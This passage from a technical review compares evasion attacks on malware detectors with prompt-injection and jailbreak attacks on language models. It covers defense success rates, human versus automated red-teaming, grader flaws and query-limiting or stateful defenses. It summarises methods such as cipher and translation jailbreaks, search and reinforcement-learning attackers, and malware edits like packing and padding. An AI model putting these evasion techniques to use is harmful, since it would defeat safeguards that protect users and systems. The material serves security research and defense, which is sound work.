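| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | – | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Search | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Search | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Search | 26% | 94% |
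| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Search | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Near 0% | Over 80%* |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search | 23% | 76%; 95% with knowledge of the defense |

*For Data Sentinel, the adaptive figure is the model's accuracy at the task that the attacker substituted for the user's. The attack got past the defense in every case. The filter figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON figures for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.*

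Knowing about MELON raised the search's success rate by 19 points, but the search had already succeeded on 76% of scenarios by responding to feedback, without being told that MELON was there. Hiding the design of such a defense would therefore give only modest protection.

These results are better evidence that the defenses are weak than that training an attacker helps. Reinforcement learning broke only four of the 12 defenses, and search using a model with fixed weights broke the other eight. Two automated attackers were tested against RPO, and the trained one beat the gradient method by only two points. The clearest sign of learning came against Data Sentinel, where the attacker's early attempts all scored badly before it improved sharply. But the team did not run the same model without training as a control, so it is unclear how much of the final success rate came from training.

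### The model behind the defense

The team also ran the search attack on AgentDojo with four base models. The next table shows success rates, with the median number of queries per success in brackets. The search stopped after 800 queries, and the medians leave out scenarios where it failed.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (13) | 75% (58) | 100% (14) | 96% (37) |
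| Spotlighting | 99% (14) | 47% (73.5) | 99% (14) | 99% (37) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% (14) | 69% (38) | 100% (17) | 99% (37) |
| Protect AI | 90% (30) | 81% (81) | 94% (22) | 94% (61) |
| PIGuard | 71% (46) | 49% (82) | 61% (45) | 64% (93) |
| PromptGuard | 94% (21) | 75% (45) | 99% (22) | 95% (53.5) |
| Model Armor | 90% (22) | 56% (76) | 82% (22) | 82% (70) |
| MELON | 89% (20) | 71% (110) | 95% (13) | 84% (77) |

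The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of defense. GPT-5 Mini with no added defense resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defense except PIGuard. PIGuard was the only defense that lowered the attack success rate by more than 25 points on all four models, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

*The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that prompting defenses add no robustness. That fits three of the models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting coincided with a drop in attack success from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the search also varies a lot from run to run, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

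Results on GPT-5 Mini also show that a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defense, but search succeeded on 47% to 81% of scenarios. The Android malware detector DRMD similarly resisted random edits but not a trained agent. In both cases, the successful attack responded to feedback.

### Unlimited compute and unequal tests

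The team gave its attackers large computing resources and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break. This is normal in security research, where a defense should hold against a well-equipped attacker who knows its design. But a defense can then count as broken even if it greatly increases the resources an attack needs. On MetaSecAlign, for example, adding MELON raised the median number of queries from 37 to 77. The malware experiments set tighter limits, such as ten edits per file or 20 submissions per app, so their success rates instead measure how often attacks succeed within those limits.

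The benchmarks also differ because the team followed each defense's original evaluation where it could, and the team warns against using the results to rank defenses. Circuit Breakers' 100% and PIGuard's 71% come from different tasks and attackers, so they do not show that Circuit Breakers is weaker. The AgentDojo results are easier to compare with one another, but the team left some tasks out of the Protect AI figures because the filter made them impossible.

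Some attackers also had more information than REPLICANT, which got only a label from its target. The search against the filters received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, and several of the reinforcement learning attacks used the target model's probabilities.

The study left out systems that settle an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because attacks on them would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems can handle only some tasks, so they aren't a general solution, but without them the study can't show that every kind of defense fails.

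### People against automated search

Human participants beat every challenge in the competition. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them with fewer queries.

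That comparison favors the people, because a scenario counted as solved if any participant solved it, while the search had only one run. If every run had an independent 69% chance on every scenario, three runs would solve $1 - 0.31^3$, or 97%, of them. The true figure would probably be lower, because the search would fail repeatedly on the harder scenarios. Still, some of the human advantage must come from having many people try.

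The gap nearly disappears when the search is compared with one person at a time. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them solved 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search solved more than each of the other two people. This comparison is rough because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Human attackers look far weaker when success is counted per attempt instead of per scenario. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success was also harder because in most scenarios an attack had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance,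 100 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time, so the same attackers could have a reported success rate of 3% or 95%, depending on how success is counted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety or an attack's strength.

Uneven effort by attackers can even make a defense look harmful. In the earlier competition, a larger share of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting than against the undefended system for four of the six models tested. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Differences in who attacked each version, and how persistently, could easily explain this.

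The evasion rates for malware agents come only from automated attackers. If people find attacks on language models that automated agents miss, a forecast based on those agents will tend to underestimate how often a defense fails. The malware record is therefore more useful for identifying weak defenses than for certifying strong ones, because a defense that resists an automated agent may still fail against a person.

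### Trained agents overtake the human figure

Human attackers' lead has looked less secure since July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play with a varied group of defending models, which also learned from the attacks. Training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. According to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13% on a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target.

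Part of the 71-point gap comes from repeated access to the target and the skill of the underlying model, rather than from attack training. GPT-5.5 without attack training did about as well as the people when asked for a single attack with no access to the target. It did much better once it could test its attacks on the target and revise them. The human figure is also an average, so it is weak evidence of what the best people could do together. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may find kinds of attack that it misses.

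The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more useful for judging the effect of training, because GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights. This is close to the control needed, given the malware results. With the same number of calls to the target, GPT-Red had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5.

In a second test, both models tried to extract private data from a coding agent in ten tasks, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. This fits the prediction from the malware experiments that training adds little against weak defenses and more against strong ones. However, ten tasks are a small sample, and the test compared the models by how much text they generated, not by calls to the target. GPT-5.5's safety training may also have limited its attacks. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by removing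 refusals first.

A trained attacker can also do worse than search methods with no attack training. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, attacked a smaller version of MetaSecAlign on 13 benchmarks. An attacker trained with a standard method succeeded on 5% of attempts, while three search methods with no attack training succeeded on 11% to 21%. The best of the trained attackers succeeded on 87%. The standard method failed because successes were too rare to learn from, which was also a problem for the 2018 malware agent. An evaluator who had used only the standard method would have concluded that the defense was strong.

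GPT-Red's lead over humans may not extend to jailbreaks in the strict sense. Wallace and colleagues note that it has had less training on requests for forbidden content and on multi-turn attacks than on other prompt injections, and they compared it with humans only on prompt injection. A person with expert knowledge of a dangerous subject, or the patience for a long conversation, may therefore have an advantage that these tests didn't measure.

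### Defenses that partly held

Newer defenses have done better against combined attacks than most of the 12 did. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defense that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. The idea is that models learn to follow instructions mainly from text, so they should be less inclined to obey those in a picture. Florian Tramèr worked on both this paper and *The Attacker Moves Second*.

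Zhang and colleagues attacked the defense with reinforcement learning, an automated search agent and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on it. They then replayed all the resulting attacks against six models and counted a scenario as lost if any attack worked. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the defense helped Claude Haiku 4.5 most, cutting the attackers' success rate from 97.6% to 9.5%. The rate fell from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 77.8% to 40.0% for Kimi-K2.6. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were already fairly resistant, with rates of 14.3% and 19.0% without the defense, which lowered each by only about two points. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the rate fell only from 100% to 97.8%.

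Pooling attacks by people and machines avoids the question of which are stronger, and gives a better estimate of what a defense faces when both are trying. It also means that readers can't tell from the headline figures how much reinforcement learning contributed. The protection depends on how developers train models today. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models to follow harmless instructions in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 points more often. The defense also offers no protection when the attacker's material is already an image.

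OpenAI reports even lower attack success rates for GPT-5.6, which it trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts on the copied competition scenarios, and OpenAI reports a 0.05% success rate for its direct prompt injections, which are typed in by the user. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, which made the test harder than replaying old prompts. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same agent, and an attacker using different methods might find weaknesses that GPT-Red's attacks don't target.

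## Edits that must keep a program working or a request intact

An evasion attempt usually counts as a success if the detector labels the file harmless, and a jailbreak attempt if a judge labels the model's answer harmful. But the attacker may have gained nothing, because the edited malware may no longer work and the model's answer may be wrong or empty. Success rates that ignore these failures are too high, by an amount that depends partly on the edits.

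### Five classes of edit

Tools for altering Windows malware mostly use four kinds of edit, and Android attacks add a fifth. All five change something that the detector measures but the program doesn't need.

The simplest edits add content that never runs, such as spare bytes at the end of the file or a section that the program never uses. These edits change the features that describe the file as a whole. EMBER, for example, uses the file's size, its number of imports, the names and sizes of its sections, the mix of byte values and statistics about readable text, according to Košťál and Jureček. These features are computed from both working code and content that never runs, so an attacker can dilute the suspicious part of a file without changing it. This can take a lot of padding; one tool that Košťál and Jureček ran increased file sizes by more than 1,000% on average in one of their two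 collections.

A second class of edits changes metadata, such as section names, dates, checksums, debugging information and the digital signature. Windows runs most ordinary programs whatever these fields contain, but a detector may still rely on them if they happened to differ between the malware and the harmless files in its training data. Anderson and colleagues noticed that their detector used section names as evidence, although the names are largely arbitrary. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* describes a more extreme case, in which Demetrio and colleagues evaded the detector MalConv more than 86% of the time by changing only a header that Windows files keep for compatibility with MS-DOS.

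Compressing a program or wrapping it in another one changes almost every static feature. The bytes, text, imports and sections that the detector examines belong mainly to the wrapper, and the original program reappears only in memory when the file runs. Compression succeeded in the 2018 study, which suggests that the detector relied more on the packaging than on the program. Blocking every compressed file would be a poor remedy, because some legitimate developers compress their programs too.

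Attackers can also replace code with different code that does the same thing. This defeats detectors that look for particular byte sequences, but it should matter much less to detectors that rely on imports or header fields. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) studied related Android attacks that disguise suspicious text and function names until the app runs. These attacks work if the detector recognizes a dangerous function only by its name.

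Edits in the fifth class transplant working code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, as the agent REPLICANT does. The detectors in the REPLICANT study mostly record whether an app contains each of thousands of items, such as a permission, a function call or a network address. A transplant can add items but never removes any, so all the original evidence of malice remains. If a detector then passes the app, irrelevant harmless items have outweighed that evidence. Some filter designs avoid this by ignoring added content.

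### Four constraints, applied to prompts

Pierazzi and colleagues used their four constraints (available transformations, preserved behavior, plausibility and survival of preprocessing) to find faults in earlier malware attacks. One attack, by Grosse and colleagues, only added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions. These additions don't change the app's behavior, but a defender can find and remove permissions that the app never uses. A second attack left traces that simple checks could find. A third may have changed what the apps did, which would explain why so many of the apps failed.

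The need to keep the input valid hardly restricts a jailbreak. A malware author can't change an arbitrary byte and expect the program to load, but any text can be a prompt, subject mainly to the model's length limit and the characters the service strips out.

Preserved behavior is harder to carry over. Pierazzi and colleagues define it through a set of tests $\Upsilon$. An edited program $z'$ counts as equivalent to the original $z$ if both give the same result on every test:

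$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![z']\!]^{\tau} \quad \text{for all } \tau \in \Upsilon$$

To apply this, a researcher runs the original and edited programs and compares them. This doesn't work for a jailbreak, because the model refuses the original request, which leaves no original answer to check the jailbroken one against. The prompt's wording and apparent subject can also change completely, as long as the answer still helps with what the attacker wanted. Even with an original answer, an exact match would be the wrong test, because two equally useful answers may not share a sentence.

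Plausibility matters only if a person will see the attack. An analyst may inspect a suspicious program, but no human reads most prompts before the model answers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks from professional testers, bug reports and published papers. Nineteen disguised the text with ciphers, so nobody would mistake them for ordinary messages. Prompt injection is different if the user might see the planted text or notice its effects, as in the competition where an attack had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer.

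Preprocessing is the malware defense that carries over best to language models. Rephrasing a prompt before the model reads it, or turning it into an image, serves the same purpose as removing dead code from a program. Either change to the prompt may destroy an attack that depends on exact wording. But rephrasing can also alter what an honest user was asking, whereas removing dead code leaves a program's behavior unchanged, so defenders of language models have to be more careful about what they change.

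### Edited programs that stop working

In 2018, Anderson and colleagues assumed that their edits would preserve function by design. When they ran ten of the evasive files in a virtual machine, only eight worked properly. The two failures disproved the assumption, but so small a sample is consistent with anywhere from about 44% to 97% of the evasive files still working.

Anderson and colleagues traced the problem partly to malware that breaks file-format rules in ways Windows tolerates. Editing software may misread such a file before changing anything. They also mention trouble with harmless programs such as PuTTY, a widely used remote-login program whose code would need repairs after the software rebuilt one of its tables.

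*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* measured the damage more systematically, applying one edit at a time to 100 harmless Windows programs and running the original and edited versions three times each in a sandbox. The researchers compared the programs' calls to outside functions, the processes they started, and the sandbox's list of notable actions. An edited program passed if at least two of these three records matched the original to within 5%. The researchers chose harmless programs because malware might detect the sandbox and behave differently.

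The next table shows how many of the 100 programs still worked after one edit. AMG is the researchers' own tool, and Pesidious is another open-source tool. A dash means no result.

| Edit | 2018 software | Pesidious | MAB-Malware | AMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add bytes at the end of the file | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Add bytes inside a section | 8 | – | 99 | 99 |
| Add a section | 4 | 85 | 75 | 98 |
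| Add an import | 20 | 42 | – | 66 |
| Rename a section | 89 | 89 | 99 | 100 |
| Remove the signature | 22 | – | 90 | 91 |
| Compress the file | 73 | – | – | – |

Adding a section broke 96 programs with the 2018 software but only two with AMG, so the software caused most of the damage, rather than the edit itself. Three unrelated small changes in the 2018 software, to section names, checksums and debugging information, each broke 10 or 11 programs. This hints at a common cause in how the software rewrites files.

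Real attacks probably break more files than the table suggests. Malware is more likely than ordinary Windows programs to have an unusual layout, and an agent often makes several edits to the same file. If each edit independently left 90% of files working, ten edits would leave $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, working. The true figure should be higher, because a file that still works after one edit will probably still work after the next. AMG's best agent could make up to 50 edits, including the import edit that broke a third of the test programs. The researchers tested the edits beforehand but didn't test the finished malware, so some of the files counted in its 53.84% evasion rate may not work.

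Many researchers have checked even less. Of 11 earlier attacks that the same paper lists, seven had no experimental check of functionality, three used a sandbox and one relied on manual examination. In 2026, Košťál and Jureček reported evasion rates of 98.35% and 92.20% against EMBER but treated functionality as beyond the scope of their work. They did find two other faults in Pesidious, which returned the same file for different inputs 2,475 times and an unmodified file 502 times across both collections, and they replaced all of these files. McFadden and colleagues also assume that REPLICANT's transplants work by construction. This is the same sort of assumption as the one made in 2018, but it is safer because the transplants are self-contained and remove nothing.

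### How broken files inflate success rates

The rate that matters to an attacker is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{evades and works}) = P(\text{evades}) \times P(\text{works} \mid \text{evades})$$

For the general malware collection in 2018, this gives 24% × 0.8, or about 19%. The second factor can be lower than the validity rate for edited files in general, because an edit that destroys part of a program may also destroy what the detector responds to. In that case, classifying the file as harmless is arguably correct.

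If a broken file earns the same reward as a working one, training will favor edits that break files whenever those edits evade detection more often. The agent then appears to improve while its output becomes less useful.

An attack can check every altered file and still have a high success rate. Anderson and colleagues describe how Xu and colleagues attacked two PDF malware detectors, using a sandbox to compare each altered file's behavior with the original's. This took a lot of computation, but the attack evaded both detectors every time and produced nearly 17,000 working variants from 500 files.

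Unrealistic attacks can also mislead defenders. Berger and colleagues retrained some detectors on altered feature vectors, which need not correspond to any working app, and others on real altered apps. They then attacked both groups with real apps. The gap between the two groups reached 96%, and retraining on feature vectors sometimes made detection worse.

### Answers that comply but don't help

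Edits to a jailbreak prompt must keep the harmful answer useful, and no sandbox can confirm that they do. Someone has to know whether the instructions would work, and testing them could be dangerous or illegal.

Early jailbreak research largely avoided the problem by counting any answer that wasn't a refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed scoring answers for content as well as compliance:

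$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates the answer from 1 to 5 on how specific and how convincing it is, and the software rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. An empty answer therefore scores no better than a refusal.

To test this grader, called StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers, then compared the median ratings with the scores from StrongREJECT and seven other graders. Five of the seven overstated success, by 0.15 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst searched for refusal phrases, and its ranking of the jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the human ranking. StrongREJECT's average error was 0.01, and another of the graders, HarmBench, did about as well.

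That is good evidence about the older graders, but agreement with paid raters is a limited standard. Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. On a question that needs a trained chemist, a confident wrong answer could fool both the grader and the raters.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the need for expert judgment by making harmless questions forbidden. They instructed or fine-tuned models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and marked the answers against known solutions. In another version, they reworded math problems to be about bombs or drugs, so that a model's existing safety training would refuse them. They defined the "jailbreak tax" as the share of accuracy lost:

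$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

*BaseUtil* is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and *JailUtil* is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak got an answer. *JailUtil* leaves out refusals, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the jailbreak succeeds.

Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems before it was instructed to refuse them. An attack called PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting the prompt for another, reduced that accuracy by 91% in relative terms, which would leave it at about 8%. The *Tree of Attacks* method also caused large losses. Simply overriding the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so the losses came from these attacks and not from the refusal. A high success rate did not imply good answers, since attacks that succeeded about equally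 often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

These results matter for learned jailbreak agents because PAIR and *Tree of Attacks* closely resemble them. An agent that rewrites a request may remove the detail that made the answer useful, just as a malware edit may get past the detector by deleting code the program needs.

### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much performance to jailbreaks as smaller ones. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found instead that more capable Claude models lost less. They tested their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost only 7.7%.

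The two results may be compatible because the attacks were different. All of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks fit the question into a fixed template, often after encoding it with a cipher. A cipher keeps all the information, so a model that is better at decoding can recover it. They found that correct answers were more common when decoding succeeded, and that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. But if an attacking model rewrites a math problem and drops a number, no target model can recover it, however capable. So the low jailbreak tax on Opus 4.6 may not apply to agents that rewrite requests.

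Zhu and colleagues also tried each jailbreak with ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score. This is reasonable for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, but it should make the tax look lower than it would be for someone who asked only once. The losses were larger on questions that required reasoning than on those that required recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost 40%.

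Defenders still can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model much less capable. Zhu and colleagues separately tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack tuned against Anthropic's classifiers. On the three models protected by those classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers and lowered performance on the benchmark questions by less than 5%. Prompts that evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't produce worse answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that arguments for a model's safety shouldn't assume a large loss of capability.

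### Graders that accept the wrong answers

The errors that Souly and colleagues found in 2024 still occur. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each. They graded the answers by searching for refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages scored 96.0% by the phrase search, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language model. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

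The third method wasn't always the strictest. It gave an attack based on fictional scenarios a success rate of 37.3%, while the classifier gave it zero. Nguyen and colleagues had no human ratings for the individual answers, so they can't say which method was right in each case. But at least one must be badly wrong if all three are supposed to measure the same thing.

Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of useless answers, and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance ($1 - 0.98^{100}$) of accepting at least one of 100 such answers. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without any jailbreak. The phrase search counted every request as a success, but only half were successes under StrongREJECT's criteria. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. The half that passed may include real lapses, since a model that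 refuses once may comply on another try.

None of these attacks was designed to fool a grader, but a trained jailbreak agent might learn to do so because the grader supplies its reward. An example from Souly and colleagues shows how easy that could be: two older graders gave full marks to a reply made up of boasts about answering and repeated scraps of the request. An agent rewarded for such replies would make the same mistake as a malware agent rewarded for broken files.

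Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, a grader judges 80 successful, and experts find that 50 of those 80 answers are useful. The judged success rate is 80% and the verified rate is 50%. Now suppose a new defense blocks the 30 useless answers and none of the useful ones. The judged rate falls to 50%, which looks like a major improvement, but the attacker still gets the same 50 useful answers.

### Verified successes and unlisted edits

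The malware record gives jailbreak researchers good reason to count only verified successes. For many prompt injections, software can easily check for success. When a jailbreak seeks dangerous knowledge, researchers can have experts check a sample of answers, then use the results to estimate the grader's error rate and correct the reported success rate. They can also measure how much a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy on harmless questions with known answers, as Nikolić and Zhu did, though the model may handle those questions differently from harmful requests.

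The finite capability set does not carry over to jailbreak agents. A malware researcher can write down ten kinds of edit, or the 4,804 code fragments in REPLICANT's largest set, and give every attacker the same list. The list is finite only because the researcher fixed it, and McFadden and colleagues say finding the strongest possible set is still an open problem. But a defender can harden a detector against everything on the list and then measure what happens when the list grows.

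Nobody can list every way to edit a prompt while keeping its request intact. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces can receive $100{,}000^{20}$, or $10^{100}$, different prompts of 20 pieces. Most are gibberish, but the rest include every way of phrasing, framing or disguising a request in that length. Researchers can group known jailbreaks into classes such as ciphers, translations and fictional scenarios, but a jailbreak agent can write a prompt that belongs to none of them.

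## Query budgets and the monitoring of repeated probing

An agent that learns from a detector's verdicts has to keep submitting inputs to it. Every submission uses some of the attacker's resources and gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. Papers often give a single query budget, although an agent uses queries for two purposes. During training, it submits many edited inputs to find out which edits work. Later, it submits a few versions of each new input until one gets through. The attacker makes the training queries only once, however many inputs follow, but has to make more queries for each new input.

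### Training budgets and budgets per input

The 2018 malware agent was trained and tested against the same detector, with 50,000 edits in training and up to ten per file in testing. Averaged over the 200 files in each test, training adds 250 queries per file, so the ten-edit limit leaves out nearly all of the probing.

MAB-Malware has no separate training phase, because the bandit learns while it attacks. It gets about 60 tries per file. In the algorithm that Song and colleagues published, each attempted edit uses one try, but the extra submissions in the removal test don't count, so the detector can receive more submissions than the limit suggests.

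REPLICANT has separate query budgets for training and attack. It trains only on the surrogate, in 25,000 attempts of up to 100 steps each. Every attempt includes at least one submission, and the agent must make an edit between submissions, so training takes between 25,000 and 1.25 million surrogate queries. In attacks on the target, which were limited to 20 submissions per app, McFadden and colleagues report that REPLICANT averaged 3.6 queries when the surrogate matched the target and 7.4 over all pairings. The best earlier Android attack averaged 6.5 and 9.3 queries in the same two comparisons, and choosing actions at random averaged 10.0 and 10.4.

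These averages partly reflect how often each attacker failed. If a failure counts as 20 queries, successful attacks took about four queries for both REPLICANT and random play, and about three for REPLICANT with a matched surrogate. Random play's average is therefore higher mainly because it failed more often.

Practising on local models also saved queries in a 2020 malware evasion contest run by Microsoft. The leading attacker tested ideas locally first and then made only 741 queries for 50 files, according to *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020). Jailbreak attacks that start from scratch on each request can use far more. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attacks on 35 harmful requests, with 9,600 queries per request for PAIR and 250,000 for Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

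| Attack | Date | Feedback from the target | Practice beforehand | Budget per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 malware agent | 2018 | Verdict, plus the detector's features | 50,000 edits, on the target | 10 edits |
| MAB-Malware | 2020 | Verdict | None | About 60 tries |
| Leading contest attacker | 2020 | Verdict | On local models, not counted | 741 queries for 50 files |
| Search in *The Attacker Moves Second* | 2025 | Responses, plus filters' scores | None | 800 queries |
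| REPLICANT | 2026 | Verdict | 25,000 attempts, on a surrogate | 20 queries |
| PAIR | 2026 | Verdict | None | 9,600 queries |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 2026 | Verdict | None | 250,000 queries |

The last column mostly gives query limits, and successful attacks often needed far fewer queries. For example, the median successful attack by the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* took between 13 and 110 queries. The figures also don't show that language models are harder to fool than malware detectors, because REPLICANT trains before the attack and the two jailbreak attacks don't.

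### What a score reveals

A verdict shows an attacker only whether an edit was enough to evade the detector, while a score also shows whether a failed edit helped. Suppose a detector blocks files that score above 0.9, and a malicious file scores 0.945. The attacker has ten possible edits. Five lower the score by 0.01 each, five raise it by 0.01, and the effects add up. An attacker who sees scores can test each edit separately, combine the five that helped, and get through on the eleventh query. With verdicts alone, all ten tests come back as blocked, and only one of the 1,023 possible combinations gets through. Trying them in random order would take 512 queries on average.

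Scores help a learning agent for the same reason. McFadden and colleagues built a second version of REPLICANT for defenders, who have full access to their own detectors. It earns a reward for each edit in proportion to how far the detector's confidence falls:

$$r_t = 5\,\big(c(s_t) - c(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $c(s)$ is the detector's confidence that the app is malware. The label-only version gets the same penalty for a near miss as for a hopeless attempt.

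In practice, it can make little difference to an attacker whether a detector returns scores or only verdicts. Song and colleagues found that a rival attack did about as well with verdicts as with scores, and sometimes better. One or two edits were usually enough to evade the detectors they tested, so an attacker needed little guidance. Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses only whether the filter blocked each query, yet it succeeded on 77% of requests against a filter that judged queries one at a time. Hiding scores takes a defender little effort, but it mostly slows attackers rather than stopping them.

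Feedback is also harder to hide with a language model than with a malware detector. The provider can keep a filter's score secret, but the model still has to answer users, and the wording of a refusal may show what triggered it. The original PAIR uses the target's replies to improve its prompts, so Sabolić and colleagues had to adapt it to work with verdicts alone.

### A limit on each account

Suppose a service suspends any account after ten rejections. At most 4.9% of each 2018 agent's training edits evaded the detector, so each agent received at least 47,550 rejections and would have needed more than 4,700 accounts. REPLICANT would need far fewer. With a matched surrogate, about 2.6 of its 3.6 submissions per app are rejected, so one account would last for almost four apps. Over all pairings, it would receive about 6.6 rejections per app, so two accounts would last for about three apps.

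Such a limit makes training on the target impractical but barely slows an agent that has already trained elsewhere. To stop that agent, the service would have to suspend accounts after one or two rejections. This would also catch legitimate users, since malware analysts submit malicious files for work and developers may resubmit a program that the detector wrongly flagged. A reasonable limit therefore mainly pushes training onto surrogates, where the defender can't observe it. That still helps if good surrogates are hard to get. The rise from 3.6 to 7.4 queries gives some idea of how many more queries an attacker needs when the surrogate is a poor match for the target.

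The limit would do more against jailbreak attacks that search from scratch. At the median query counts in *The Attacker Moves Second*, one success would use up two to eleven accounts. Boundary Point Jailbreaking could need thousands of accounts. However, an attacker who finds a jailbreak that works for many requests can reuse it without repeating the search, and each later use may take only one query.

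### Comparing a submission with earlier ones

A stateful defense stores earlier submissions and compares each new one with them. Unlike a count of rejections, this comparison uses the content of the submissions. It can reveal an evasion agent because the agent's submissions are usually versions of the same file.

PEberus, the detector that won the defenders' half of the 2020 contest, had a simple stateful component. It stored every file that it classified as malicious. When a new file passed all the other checks, PEberus compared it with the stored files and blocked it if any of them was too similar:

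$$\min_{h \in H} \lVert v(z) - v(h) \rVert_1 < \tau$$

$H$ is the set of stored files, and $v(z)$ is a list of numbers that describe the mix of bytes in file $z$ and how disordered they are. The double bars are the sum of the absolute differences between two such lists, and the defender chooses the threshold $\tau$. An attacker who starts with a file that PEberus already detects must therefore produce a version that gets past the classifiers and also differs enough from the original file and every failed version of it.

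Quiring and colleagues considered storing harmless files as well, to detect any run of similar submissions, but decided against it. The contest allowed false alarms on at most 1% of harmless files, and the organizers might have submitted the same harmless files repeatedly to check this. A real service would have the same problem whenever many people submitted the same popular installer. They did not measure how much the stateful component contributed, and there is little for it to detect when an attacker makes only 741 queries. They expected attackers to query more systematically as detectors improved.

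Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, describe a more elaborate system. They present it as the first stateful defense against query attacks on malware detectors, although PEberus had a simple one three years earlier. MalProtect keeps the last 10,000 submissions from all users in one history, because an attacker could get around separate histories by using several accounts. It represents each program as a list of ones and zeros that record which features the program has. Two of its scores compare the latest submission with the history:

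$$S_1 = \frac{\bar{d} - d_{\min}}{\bar{d}} \qquad\qquad S_2 = \frac{m_{\max} - \bar{m}}{\bar{m}}$$

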